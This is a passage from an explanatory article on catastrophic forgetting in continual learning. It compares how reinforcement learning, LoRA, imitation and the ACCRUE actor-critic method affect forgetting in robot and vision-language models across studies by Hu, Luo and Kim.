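The imitation result is the clearest, because that version evidently learned each task well and then forgot it. The small network lost only 11.4 points because its success rate was already low. Its figures imply that it succeeded in at most about 28% of episodes right after training on each of the first four tasks, although it had started at 66.8%. It also lacked the large model's pretraining, so the test doesn't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

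Hu and colleagues also measured how strongly updates for a new task interfere with skills the model has already learned, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. In a network with billions of weights, most ways of changing the weights have little effect on old skills.

Low rank alone does not seem to explain why LoRA reduces forgetting. At rank 512, LoRA's updates were on average about as complex as those of unrestricted training, but the model lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. Unrestricted training changed some layers far more than others, and its total change was about ten times as large. It also used the same learning rate as the LoRA runs, which may have been too high for training every weight, so some of its forgetting may come from oversized updates.

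GRPO often includes an explicit penalty on KL divergence, but Hu and colleagues set it to zero. So any tendency to stay close to the old behaviour came from learning on the robot's own attempts and from the restricted updates.

### Where reinforcement learning did forget

Luo and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, not robots. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights on five tasks: medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that were unfamiliar to the models, because older ones may resemble pretraining material, which could make forgetting look milder than it is.

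On the 4-billion-weight model, GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, averaged 70.1% accuracy across tasks when each had just been trained, and 55.9% at the end of the sequence. The loss was 17.7 points per earlier task, calculated the same way as for Hu and colleagues. GRPO lost 13.6 points, and supervised training, the equivalent of imitation, lost 28.1. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than imitation, but it still caused a lot.

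To reduce forgetting, Luo and colleagues identified the weights that changed most during each task and penalized later changes to them. This reduced the loss to 3.0 points per earlier task, while accuracy on new tasks was almost the same as with GSPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

### Learning the new task, copying the old one

On-policy methods such as GRPO need many fresh attempts, which are slow to collect on a real robot. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses off-policy learning. Before each new task, it trains the large robot model to imitate demonstrations of all the tasks so far, then freezes it. A small actor network adjusts the movements the model proposes, and a small critic network rates the result. Both networks carry over from one task to the next.

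The program keeps a limited number of recorded episodes from each old task. Plain replay would use them to train both the critic and the actor. The danger is that a critic with so few old episodes rates old actions badly, and an actor that follows those ratings then unlearns what it could do. ACCRUE trains the critic only on the new task. The actor minimizes the average of

[ −Q(s, a, ã) + β‖a − ã‖² ] + λ‖π(s_old, ã_old) − â_old‖²

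The part in brackets applies to the new task. It favours actions a that the critic scores highly and that stay near the large model's proposal ã. The last term applies to the stored episodes. It doesn't use the critic and only trains the actor to reproduce â_old, the action its previous version would have taken.

Kim and colleagues tested this in simulation on threading a nut, inserting a peg and meshing gears. When the tasks were learned in that order, forgetting lowered success on earlier tasks by an average of 52.9 percentage points with plain replay and 3.7 with ACCRUE. Across four different orders, the average loss was 51.6 points with plain replay and 6.8 with ACCRUE, and average final success was 62.6% and 91.7%, respectively.

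Plain replay led to more forgetting than a version that kept no old episodes, which lost 40.9 points. This fits the explanation that bad ratings cause the forgetting. Copying seems to matter more than keeping old episodes out of the critic's training. When Kim and colleagues trained the critic on old episodes too but kept the copying, forgetting rose only to 0.067 in the first order. The method also needs enough stored episodes, since forgetting was about three times as high with ten per task as with 100.

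They then trained a real arm on two sequences, one with three assembly tasks and one with five. The arm kept 20 episodes per task and trained on each task until it succeeded in 19 of its last 20 attempts. Carrying over the actor and critic cut practice time on later tasks by 31.0% to 68.5%, compared with starting both networks afresh. When retested on earlier tasks, the arm succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials in every test, and in 19.4 on average.

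Eighteen successes in 20 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%, but a collapse like the one with plain replay in simulation would have been obvious. The tests on the real arm did not include plain replay for comparison, so it is uncertain whether the copying caused the low forgetting.

### How much the protocols explain

The experiments differed in what the large model had seen before it began to learn tasks in sequence:

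| Experiment | Tasks the base model had already seen | What training changed | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, libero-spatial | The whole group, in a few demonstrations | LoRA weights of a robot model | 0.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, GSPO | None deliberately; chosen to be unfamiliar | An image-and-text model | 17.7 |
| Kim and colleagues, plain replay | Only those up to the current one | A small actor and critic | 51.6 |
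| Kim and colleagues, ACCRUE | Only those up to the current one | A small actor and critic | 6.8 |

Kim and colleagues point out that Hu and colleagues' base model had already trained on all the tasks. Hu and colleagues also chose tasks on which the model had some success but could still improve. Reinforcement learning therefore had to refine existing skills, which may require smaller changes than learning new ones.

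Earlier exposure could explain much of the difference between the results of Hu and Luo, but so could the similarity of the tasks. All five training tasks in libero-spatial ask the robot to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. An update that improves one may well help the others, whereas practice with visual puzzles does little to help a model read medical images. The two teams also trained different kinds of models, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from earlier exposure.

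The difference between plain replay and ACCRUE lies in how they used the old episodes. Both had the same base model, saw the same demonstrations and learned off-policy, so neither earlier exposure nor off-policy learning can explain the gap. Plain replay's heavy forgetting does not contradict Hu and colleagues, because their recipe trains a large pretrained network, not a small new one.

Kim and colleagues also ran Hu's recipe on their own assembly tasks. The resulting model forgot only 6.1 points, slightly less than ACCRUE, but its final success was 59.4%, below the 68.7% the large model reached after imitation alone, so it had gained little to forget. It may have had too little practice, since the run had 500,000 simulation steps per task, while Hu and colleagues had allowed up to about 5.2 million for libero-spatial. Kim and colleagues specify the gradual release of demonstrations for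 the methods with a small actor and critic but not for this run, so it doesn't isolate the effect of earlier exposure.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same robot model with Hu's recipe and the same amount of practice. One copy would see demonstrations of every task in advance, while the other would see demonstrations only of the tasks reached so far. The evaluation should include moved objects and altered starting poses, because standard scores can hide forgetting.
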